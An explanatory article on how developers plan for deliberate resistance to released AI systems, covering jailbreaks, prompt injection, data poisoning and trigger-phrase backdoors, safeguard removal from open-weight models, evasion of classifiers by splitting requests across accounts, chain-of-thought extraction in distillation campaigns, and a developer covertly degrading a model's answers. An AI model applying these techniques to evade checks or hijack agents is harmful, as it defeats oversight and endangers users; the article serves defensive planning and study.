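# Planning for adversarial resistance after an AI deployment

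## Who resists an AI system after release, and what a plan has to cover

Planning for adversarial resistance is the part of AI risk management that deals with people and organisations that deliberately work against an AI system once it is in use. Some want the system to do things its makers have ruled out. Others want to copy it, use it for fraud or espionage, or get rid of it. The organisations that build and run AI systems try to foresee this opposition, test against it before release, watch for it afterwards and keep some means of responding. An AI system that itself misbehaves is a separate problem.

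### The basic terms

Resistance means deliberate action by people or organisations against a released AI system, or against the limits its makers put on it. Developers and deployers plan for it, and one company can be both. A developer trains and releases a model, as OpenAI does with its GPT models. A deployer uses a model in its own product or operations, as an airline does when it runs its customer-service chat on a GPT model.

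A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent misuse, such as banning the account of someone who keeps asking for help with fraud. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts safeguards by where they act. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, automatically scan requests and answers, check who gets access, or share warnings with governments and others outside the company. This is the industry's account of its own practice, though it is fairly frank about weaknesses. For example, further training on a few dozen harmful examples can undo a model's refusal training.

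A classifier usually does the automated scanning. It is a smaller system that labels requests or outputs as allowed or harmful, often to block the harmful ones. For example, it might read a message asking how to make nerve gas and block it before the main model answers.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, for example by wrapping a forbidden request in fiction. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that a model reads, so that it acts against its user or operator. For example, an email might contain a line telling the recipient's AI assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, which lets an attacker disguise instructions as data. The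 user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim of a prompt injection.

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. Developers legitimately do this with their own models. Distillation becomes resistance when a company asks a rival's model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers without permission. Data poisoning is placing material in training data to degrade or steer the model. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

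### Three groups of opponents

An opponent's options depend largely on their access. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four kinds: control over some of the training data, the ability to send queries, control over documents or web pages that the model will read, and control over the model itself. The groups have different combinations of these.

Users are the largest group and mostly the least hostile. Many want the product without one limit that annoys them, such as a chatbot's refusal to write a violent scene for a novel. Others object to the system itself, because its developer trained it on their pictures or because their employer brought it in to do part of their job. A user acting alone has little more than an account and the freedom to complain or refuse. Artists can also alter their work before they post it, and that work may end up in training data. Users are strongest in large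 numbers, because thousands of people trying things in their spare time will find combinations that no test team thought of and tell each other about them.

Competitors want the capability without paying for the research, and to get it they need to query the model many times. A company distilling a rival's model can ask sensible questions that a classifier for harmful requests would not flag. In a related attack, model extraction, the attacker uses queries to recover a model's parameters or internal design. Developers can limit queries and look for suspicious ones, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around both measures.

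Hostile actors are criminals and state-backed groups. They want to use a model against third parties, for fraud or break-ins, or to turn somebody else's system against the people who rely on it, for example through prompt injection. They have money and patience, and they can run many accounts at once. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that one common type of classifier, a language model prompted to judge each message, tends to fail when an attacker splits a request into harmless-looking steps or spreads it over several accounts.

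The groups overlap, since a criminal can use a jailbreak the day after a hobbyist posts it for fun. Sorting opponents by motive is still useful because motive determines what will deter them. The threat of a ban is more likely to deter a hobbyist, who cares about her account, than a criminal, who would lose almost nothing.

### Why an opponent differs from a malfunction

A test on a representative sample can predict how often a system will make ordinary errors. If a transcription system gets three words in a hundred wrong on such a sample of calls, it will probably get about three in a hundred wrong next month, because callers do not change much in a month. The test does not predict how often the system will fail against an opponent, who chooses inputs after finding out what gets through.

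*Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by comparing malware detection with coding assistants. People who write malicious software disguise what it does, and some pad their files to a size that is awkward to analyse. A coding assistant works for someone who wants it to succeed, and its task changes only as fast as programming languages do. Several of the authors work for the security vendor CrowdStrike, so they have some interest in making security look hard. The contrast also seems overstated for coding assistants. An assistant that reads web pages or other people's code will sometimes encounter text planted by an attacker, and Vassilev and colleagues count that kind of hijacking among the main risks for agents, meaning programs in which a model acts through tools over many steps. Whether a setting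 is adversarial depends on whether somebody gains from the system's errors, and that can change for a product that nobody used to attack.

### Spam filtering

Early spam filters did well until spammers learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. The filters' makers adjusted, and the spammers found new tricks. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) studied this contest experimentally in *Adversarial Classification*.

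The experiment started from naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the time. It gives each word a score, the logarithm of how many times more likely the word is to appear in spam than in legitimate mail. It then adds up the scores, adjusts for how common spam is overall, and classifies the message as spam if the total is above a threshold. The threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In one version of the experiment, a correct decision earned 1 point, letting a spam message through lost 1 and blocking a legitimate message lost 10, so the filter should block a message only when the odds that it is spam are better than 5.5 to 1.

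In one test of a spam filter, the spammer gained 20 points for each message that got through and lost 1 point for each word he added, so he would add up to 20 words, starting with those the filter scored as most legitimate. The test used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages when the spammer changed nothing, 408 when he could only swap words for synonyms, and all 481 when he could add words. It blocked 2 legitimate messages in every case, so complaints about lost mail would not have revealed the problem.

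The researchers also tested how the filter handled ordinary change, as opposed to change made by an opponent. To imitate ordinary change, they trained the filter on the linguistics mail and ran it on a different collection, in which the legitimate messages were about conferences and jobs. It did only marginally worse than a filter trained on the new collection. Dalvi and colleagues point out that the methods already available for handling drifting data do not allow for change that depends on the classifier itself.

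Their remedy was a filter that works out, for each innocent-looking message, how likely it is that a spammer made it by disguising spam. Against added words this filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail at all; against synonyms it missed 164. Those results are impressive but they rest on generous assumptions. Both sides know each other's costs, the spammer knows the original filter's scores, and he plans his disguise as though the filter had not changed. In a simplified version where the two sides took turns, the contest over added words never settled. Words that spammers overused became suspicious, the spammers dropped them, the words began to look innocent again and the spammers came back to them. (A later section takes up game models of this kind.)

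### Microsoft's Tay

Some filters also keep learning from the mail they receive, which gives opponents a second way to attack them. In the years around 2016, according to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's classifier so that other malicious mail would pass. Microsoft had a more public version of this problem in March 2016.

Tay was an experimental chatbot from Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit. Anyone could talk to it on Twitter, Kik or GroupMe, and it picked up language from those conversations. Users had it posting racist and anti-Semitic abuse in less than a day, and Microsoft took it down. CNN (2016) reported that Tay would post whatever a user wrote after telling it to "repeat after me", and that other users coaxed it into agreeing with hateful statements.

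Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote that the company was "deeply sorry" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). In an explanation quoted by CNN, Microsoft said it had prepared for many types of abuse but had "made a critical oversight for this specific attack", which it described as coordinated. If Microsoft's account of its own preparation is accurate, more testing of the same sort would not have fixed the planning failure, because the team had covered the abuses it could imagine and the users tried another.

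Accounts differ on what users did to Tay. Vassilev and colleagues list it as a real case of data poisoning, saying that the system updated itself in real time from what users wrote. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) counted "learning" among the "somewhat inappropriate" words being used about Tay at the time. The echo trick needed no learning, since the user supplied the sentence and the bot posted it. The difference matters for the repair, because an operator can switch off an echo feature but has to find and remove the contaminated material if abuse has got into a system's stored language.

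### What each form of release leaves open to change

Microsoft could end the episode quickly because Tay was, in CNN's description, "essentially one central program". Not every developer can do the same. Access to a model varies along a range, and three forms matter most for planning: systems a company keeps for internal use, services outsiders reach over the internet, and models anyone can download.

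The first is the hosted service, in which the model stays on the developer's machines. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's capabilities, lists what a host can still do after release: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, investigate abuse, cut off individual customers, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. A fix reaches every user at once. A host can also withdraw a model temporarily, and a later section covers one such case, the 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These powers depend on somebody spotting the abuse, and they don't extend beyond the service. If a competitor has trained its own model on the hosted model's answers, the developer cannot shut down that copy.

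When a deployer builds a product on a model hosted by another company, the developer and the deployer each control part of the defence. The developer can retrain the model or tighten its classifiers. The deployer can rewrite the model's standing instructions, decide which files and tools it may use, add its own filters or move to another supplier. The deployer cannot repair the model, and a new jailbreak may work on its product before it has heard of the jailbreak. The product can also add weaknesses that the model alone lacks, such as access to customer records. Vassilev and colleagues judge that no current defence stops every prompt injection, and they suggest that designers assume some will succeed and limit in advance what a hijacked model could reach.

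When a developer releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, it loses nearly all of these powers. People can modify, host and share copies without the developer's knowledge, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats such releases as irreversible and emphasizes what happens before them. Developers can ship filters with the weights, but according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), anyone who has the model can trivially disable them, and people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to remove the safeguards. Enough further training can defeat any safeguard, so tamper-resistance can only make removing it more laborious.

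The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which creates a significant barrier for many casual malicious users but does not affect copies already made. Open weights also have benefits, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* acknowledges even though it argues against open release of the most capable systems. People can run a model privately, adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, audit it independently and avoid dependence on a few suppliers.

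Open-weight models also create risks for developers of hosted models. Attackers can develop a jailbreak on an open-weight model, whose internals they can inspect, and then try it on a closed one. Vassilev and colleagues report that some such attacks work on both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. Benchmarks are an imperfect guide to misuse, but the gap suggests that some capabilities that hosts restrict today will soon be available in copies that nobody can recall.

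### The tasks of a plan

Planners first list who is likely to resist the system, what each would gain and what access each has. The Frontier Model Forum calls this threat modelling and uses it to choose and test safeguards. Planners then model how these opponents will respond once a safeguard is in place, since spammers, for example, change their messages when they face a new filter.

The planners then test the system by attacking it themselves or bringing in a red team, a group whose job is to find its weaknesses. Developers test safeguards one at a time and then together, because some gaps appear only when two safeguards interact. Vassilev and colleagues want people who propose a defence to try to break it too, because many defences that looked strong soon failed against attacks nobody had foreseen.

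After release, a developer has to monitor for resistance and respond to it by repairing a safeguard, banning accounts or withdrawing the system. Both tasks require powers that an open-weight developer has given up, so it has to do most of its work before release.

The last task is to fund all of this for as long as the system is in use. Dalvi and colleagues already complained in 2004 about the human effort spent repeatedly bringing filters back up to standard, and they expected that even filters built to adapt would always need regular attention from people.

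## Anticipating users, workers and artists

Users, workers and artists who resist an AI system usually have no criminal intent. Planners can foresee much of their opposition by working out what each group loses from a release and whether its members can go elsewhere. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit (leaving) from voice (staying and complaining). *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) draws on research showing that users of online platforms are more likely to protest when leaving is difficult and they have few other ways to be heard.

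Opposition of this kind takes four forms. People work around a system's limits, organise protests, refuse or undermine the system at work, or withhold or alter the data that models learn from.

### Working around limits

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 and traced them to 131 online communities. Only 28 accounts kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. This suggests that a few persistent hobbyists invent many of the prompts and others copy them.

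A developer may be tempted to hide a limit, since users cannot easily probe one they do not know about. Anthropic tried this with Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026. It deliberately weakened the model's answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, without notifying users. When the safeguards flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, however, the user saw a notice and a weaker model took over.

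Anthropic disclosed the covert limits on Claude Fable 5 in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the developer's report on its safety testing, and estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested within hours, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the practice appalling, and the policy analyst Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else. The 0.03% estimate probably understated how many people had reason to care, because any AI researcher who got a poor answer could now suspect that the limits had caused it.

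Anthropic reversed the policy the next day and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Its explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, was that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden one could ship quickly, aim more narrowly and catch few harmless requests. Flagged requests would now go visibly to an older model, Opus 4.8, and customers using the programming interface (API) would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. (Some blocking of harmless requests is deliberate, a safety margin that a later section explains.)

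Anthropic stopped concealing the restriction but kept it. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) describes the restriction's purpose as keeping Chinese AI labs away from the model's abilities. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

Anthropic had reason to expect trouble, because developers had complained earlier in 2026 about unannounced changes to its coding tool, Claude Code, that they said had made it worse. OpenAI had faced similar anger in September 2025, after it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive conversation, whatever model the user had picked.

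### The protest over GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, the previous default, for most users. Users began protesting under #Keep4o within hours. One Reddit post calling the change a bait-and-switch got 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, and the poster said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would come back. OpenAI soon restored it as an option for all paying subscribers, and VentureBeat reported that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

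Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Posts that mentioned losing the choice of model were nearly twice as likely as others to make claims about users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%). The difference in language of grief and betrayal was smaller and could be due to chance. Lai concludes that the forced loss of choice was a key catalyst in turning private complaints into a collective protest. The data show only an association, and the posts came from 381 accounts. The two measures may also partly overlap, because complaining about losing a choice is close to claiming a right to it.

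On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would again remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, this time on February 13. OpenAI (2026) said that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It also said that it had since built more warmth and customisation into newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure counts all ChatGPT users, most of them could not have chosen GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers.

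The #keep4o protest was bigger the second time. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that daily volume peaked around the February retirement. An AI model sorted the posts by content. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style and answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Only about 2% of all interpretable posts were mainly about switching to something else, which fits Lai's observation that people who saw GPT-4o as a particular companion did not think they could move it to another service. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each, and people who use a protest hashtag are mostly protesters, so Wu's figures describe a committed group and cannot show what most users wanted.

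OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on schedule, although Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described users in revolt three days before the deadline, partly over the newer model's colder personality.

### Robotaxis, and where objection becomes abuse

Unlike ChatGPT users, who can close their accounts, people who share a street with driverless taxis cannot opt out of them, so they complain to regulators or act on the street. In 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel disabled Waymo and Cruise cars by putting traffic cones on them and, as Fortune (2023) reported, published video instructions before a hearing of the state regulator. The regulator still voted 3–1 on August 10, 2023 to let both companies charge for driverless rides at any hour. Cruise's cars came off the road only after a collision that October led the state's motor-vehicle department and then the regulator to suspend its permits,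 according to KQED.

In Denver, where Waymo started service in September 2026, one man has been throwing eggs at the cars and boxing them in with traffic cones, which the cars treat as marking a closed area. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* cites a Waymo investigator who counted about 30 incidents, and puts the cost at about $2,000, mostly for taking cars out of service to clean them. The district attorney's office first said that no crime had occurred because there was no damage. It then said it was collecting evidence of damage and looking for a legal way to stop him, as Tangermann (2026) reported in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*. As of December 3, it was unclear whether police could charge him.

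Nobody has confirmed the man's motive. His car belongs to a company that supplies vehicles to drivers for Waymo's competitor Lyft, which suggests a grievance about lost income. The motive is less clear in other cases. When people burned several Waymo cars during immigration protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, Waymo told CBS News that it did not believe anyone had targeted its vehicles intentionally. Waymo has an interest in believing this, but it may be right. A planner who counts every damaged car as opposition to AI will overestimate the opposition and may choose the wrong remedy.

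Motives are hard to establish, so planners do better to sort resistance by conduct. In January 2026 about two dozen Uber and Lyft drivers and supporters demonstrated outside the California regulator's offices, and one told the Associated Press that he objected to unequal standards, not to the technology. His complaint had merit. Police in San Bruno had been unable to ticket a Waymo for an illegal U-turn because it had no driver. Complaints, petitions, demonstrations, boycotts and refusals to buy are legitimate whether or not the company likes them, and the company should pass them to staff who can change the product.

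Damaging property, threatening people and exposing other people's data are abuse even when the grievance behind them is fair. San Francisco prosecutors charged one man with 17 counts of vandalism over attacks on Waymo cars in June 2024, and another with four counts in August 2025. Blocking cars with cones is a less clear case, and its seriousness depends largely on whether anyone is inside. An empty taxi loses some time, but passengers can be frightened, as SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes. In January 2026 a man punched the windows of a Waymo for six minutes with three passengers inside. Waymo's support line told them to stay in the car, and they had no way to drive it away. Plans for obstruction therefore have to include passengers, who are easy to forget when the focus is on protecting cars.

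### Refusal and sabotage at work

The most widely quoted figures on workplace resistance come from two surveys by Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence. Writer sells AI agents to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. In 2025 they surveyed 1,600 American employees and executives, and 31% of employees admitted to behaviour that the survey classed as sabotage. In 2026 they surveyed 2,400 people in the US, the UK and Europe, half of them senior executives. That year the figure was 29% among all employees and 44% among Gen Z employees, according to Fortune (2026).

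These figures are a poor measure of opposition to AI because their definition of sabotage includes entering company information into public AI tools and using tools the employer has not approved. An employee who does that probably likes AI and finds the official tool inadequate. It may be a serious leak, but the remedy is likely to be a better official tool. Workplace Insight's *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI* separates out the roughly one in ten respondents to the 2025 survey who had deliberately lowered the quality of their work, tampered with performance metrics or refused to use AI at all. That share is a better estimate of real resistance, though it still combines open refusal with deception, and people may not answer such questions honestly.

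Tampering matters more to planners than its frequency suggests, because a manager who sees poor results cannot tell whether the tool is bad or somebody has made it look bad. The Star's *Survey* (2025) describes employees altering metrics to make an AI tool appear to underperform. Employers may also be leading employees to hide their resistance. In Writer's 2026 survey, 60% of companies planned to lay off employees who would not adopt AI, which gives a sceptical employee a good reason to pretend to adopt it.

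### Artists' defences

Artists usually cannot stop developers from collecting the work they post. Glaze and Nightshade, two free tools from a University of Chicago group, make changes to a picture that people barely notice but that cause an image generator trained on it to learn something false.

Glaze protects an artist's style from imitation by image generators. An imitator typically takes an existing generator and trains it further on the artist's pictures. Before she posts a picture, Glaze makes a version of it in a very different style, such as a Van Gogh oil painting. It then makes small changes to the original's pixels that move the picture towards that version in the model's internal representation, while keeping the visible difference under a set limit. People still see her drawing, but the imitator's model learns the wrong style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, surveyed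 more than a thousand artists and reported that the tool disrupted over 92% of imitation attempts under normal conditions, and over 85% when the imitator tried countermeasures.

Nightshade is a tool for attacking image generators. It alters a picture of a dog so that it still looks like a dog to people but resembles a cat to the model, while the caption still says "dog". A model trained on enough of these pictures draws cats when a user asks for dogs. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2024) explain in *Nightshade* that the attack needs few pictures because a generator may train on billions of images, but only a small number of them show any particular thing. Fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt a single prompt in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, and the damage spread to related prompts.

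Other researchers soon found ways to undo both Glaze and Nightshade. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) showed that simple techniques, including adding a little noise and running the picture through an ordinary upscaling tool, removed the protection of Glaze and similar tools well enough for successful imitation. *LightShed* (Foerster and colleagues, 2025) detected Nightshade's alterations with 99.98% accuracy and could then strip them out. Imitators can also wait for better removal tools, because an artist cannot improve the protection on a picture that somebody has already downloaded.

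The tools may still be worth using, because a careless scraper has to spend some effort cleaning the pictures. Artists' alterations are a nuisance that a developer can filter out, at least with present tools, but filtering doesn't resolve the artists' grievance. Altering one's own pictures on one's own website seems legitimate, though a poisoned model can also frustrate users who took nothing from anyone. A developer that licenses pictures, or leaves out those whose makers object, removes the main reason artists have for altering them.

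### How few it takes

The number of documents an attacker needs to poison a language model may not grow with the size of the model or its training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in documents that taught the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not reliably with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its data. People used to assume that an attacker would have to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison.

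One person could write 250 documents, but the researchers tested for gibberish, a crude and fairly harmless effect that they chose because it is easy to measure. They do not know whether 250 documents would be enough for much larger models or subtler behaviour. The documents must also get past the developer's filtering. The finding is more worrying for sabotage by a hidden trigger than for protest, because ordinary users who never type the trigger would see no effect.

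Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, offer a theory of when a small group can steer a model. They imagine a platform that trains a classifier on its members' data, for example one that reads freelancers' CVs and assigns skills. A group agrees to add a signal to their CVs, such as an unusual formatting character, and to label those CVs with the skill they want. They succeed if the trained classifier then assigns that skill to any CV that contains the signal. The main result is a guaranteed minimum for the success rate S:

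S ≥ 1 − Δ × ξ × (1 − α)/α − ε/(1 − ε)

Here α is the group's share of the data and ξ is the share of everyone else's CVs that contain the signal by chance. Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly those chance cases point to a different skill. ε measures how far the trained classifier falls short of the best predictions its data would support.

Suppose the platform has 100,000 CVs and 1,000 freelancers take part, so α is 1%. One in every thousand other CVs happens to contain the character. Assume the worst case for the group (Δ = 1) and a perfectly trained classifier (ε = 0). Among the other 99,000 CVs, 99 contain the character by chance, so the guarantee is 1 minus 99/1,000, or about 90%. With only 100 participants, or 0.1% of the CVs, about as many other CVs contain the character by chance as there are participants, and the guarantee falls to almost nothing. But if those 100 people choose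 a character that is ten times rarer, only about 10 other CVs contain it, and the guarantee returns to about 90%.

The group has to outnumber the ordinary data that contains its signal, and the rest of the data hardly matters. This helps explain the poisoning study, where nothing else in the training text contained the trigger. Illustrators who want a generator to get dogs wrong have a harder task, because they compete with every ordinary picture of a dog. Hardt and colleagues tested the theory with more than two thousand training runs on tens of thousands of real CVs from a freelancing platform, and the results followed it closely. The formula assumes that the platform trains on whatever it receives, but a platform that noticed the odd character could quickly delete it.

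### What planners can do in advance

The best evidence on the effect of advance notice comes from GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew twice. In August 2025 it gave users no real warning and reversed the decision within days. In 2026 it gave two weeks' warning, which barely counts as "plenty of notice", and went ahead despite further protest. The notice evidently did not prevent anger, and it gave people time to organise. It may have made the decision easier to defend, but by then OpenAI had also changed the replacement model and most GPT-4o users had switched away from it, so it is unclear how much the notice contributed.

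The six months between the two withdrawals gave people time to move their work. By OpenAI's account, few were still using GPT-4o at the end, though those who stayed were presumably the most attached. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a more deliberate transition, in which organisations can keep older models for a limited time while they adapt. The company has to pay to run the old models, but this seems a sensible default wherever customers have built work around one.

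The evidence for appeals is weaker. None of these cases tested one, but the dispute over Fable 5 shows that users must know when a limit has affected them before they can appeal. A notice with a stated reason lets someone with a harmless request contest the decision, but it can also help a determined opponent learn what to avoid, which was Anthropic's original worry. A low percentage of affected traffic should not reassure a company much, since even a tiny share of a large service can be many people (the arithmetic for false alarms is in a later section).

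The 2023 Hollywood screenwriters' strike is a strong example of the value of consulting workers about AI. It lasted 148 days, and the contract that ended it bars studios from requiring writers to use AI but lets writers use it with the studio's consent. The strike had several causes, so it is hard to say how much earlier talks about AI would have helped. Still, the contract shows that workers who resist AI may accept it under certain conditions, as the San Francisco driver's complaint about unequal standards also suggests. Employers who ask beforehand can learn those conditions without a strike.

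Loosening a restriction removes the reason to work around it, and OpenAI promised in its retirement notice to reduce unnecessary refusals and preachy answers. It is unknown how many people would stop using jailbreaks as a result. Giving users what they ask for can also bring back a hazard. Wu notes that OpenAI had to roll back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and that OpenAI presented lower emotional reliance as an improvement in GPT-5. OpenAI may have been trying to reduce some of what the protesters missed. A developer in that position can keep its decision and still owe users an honest explanation, time to adjust and a replacement that can handle their tasks.

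## Anticipating competitors

A competitor can distil a rival's model to get some of its abilities at lower cost. It can also release a model with fewer limits, which puts pressure on the rival to loosen its safeguards. Developers complain that others train on their work without permission, and artists make a similar complaint about developers.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a five-page industry brief from the Frontier Model Forum, calls distillation authorised when a company distils its own models or when an open model's licence allows it, and adversarial when someone obtains the outputs covertly or indirectly, often in breach of the developer's terms. The distinction is mostly one of permission, because the training itself can be identical. The brief uses "malicious actors" for all adversarial distillers, including those who want help with a weapon and those who want a cheaper coding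 assistant.

### How a rival copies a model

The rival first needs access. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a Chinese lab cannot simply open an account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes proxy services that resell access through networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. The law and policy site Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

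A rival can also get a deployed model's outputs through other people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts of strangers' conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax used a shell company to run a reseller offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and of saving exchanges for training. Moonshot allegedly presented Claude's answers to its customers as those of its own model, Kimi.

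Next, the rival collects a large number of the model's outputs. In one of Anthropic's examples, a typical request asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which any business might want. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

The most valuable output is the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, because the student model can imitate the method as well as the result. The Frontier Model Forum lists three ways to extract it. The attacker can ask for the reasoning directly, ask the model to criticise and improve reasoning the attacker supplies, or ask it to grade another model's work and explain the grade.

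Developers usually hide the full chain of thought, so rivals look for ways to recover it. Some services send the customer's software an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the software returns with the next request so that the developer does not have to store it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes how attackers moved the encrypted copy into another conversation and got a model to write out its contents. Independent researchers demonstrated a similar weakness at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July 2026. They could no longer reproduce it after the companies acknowledged their report.

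Finally, the rival trains its model. In supervised fine-tuning, the student practises predicting the teacher's recorded answers until it produces similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts tasks and the training program rewards high-scoring attempts. The teacher can supply the scores, which is how Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude. The Forum also describes a method in which the rival trains a separate program to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, then rewards the student for answers the program cannot distinguish from the teacher's.

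Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. It concluded that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller and cheaper system, but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that other models' outputs help mainly with post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks. Pretraining, which builds its basic abilities, still takes enormous computing power, he said.

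The copy also lacks the original's safeguards. Classifiers and account checks stay on the developer's servers, and a rival who collects answers to coding questions will collect few refusals, so the copy gets little training in when to refuse. Anthropic reports that its own research found a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contain little about either. This finding needs outside confirmation because Anthropic wants governments to act against distillation. A rival can train its own refusals into the copy.

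### What copying costs

Anthropic says that operators affiliated with Alibaba ran the largest campaign it has measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. They targeted Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Opus 4.6's list price was $5 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and $25 per million output tokens.

If an average exchange had 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) in each direction, the campaign would have used 302 billion input tokens, costing about $1.5 million, and 302 billion output tokens, costing about $7.6 million. The total would be about $9 million, or 6 cents an exchange. Coding agents have much longer inputs because the model rereads files and earlier steps. With 20,000 input tokens per exchange, the total would be about $23 million.

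OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for its V3 model cost about $5.6 million in computing, excluding earlier research and experiments. Alibaba's bill at list prices would therefore have been less than a quarter of the cost of training GPT-4, but more than the cost of V3's final run. A copier has to pay for both collection and training, because it needs a base model to train on the collected data.

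The larger saving is in research and expert labour. Having people write 151 million worked answers at $10 each would cost $1.5 billion. The copier may also pay less than the list price, since Anthropic says the proxy networks use stolen cards and access keys. However, Alibaba also used Claude for engineering work, so some of the exchanges may not have been training material.

### The 2026 disclosures and the replies

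Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all complained in February 2026 about distillation attacks on their models. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, and OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to copy American models. Anthropic named three companies and counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it named seven companies.

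| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
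| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count given |
| SenseTime | not named | no count given |

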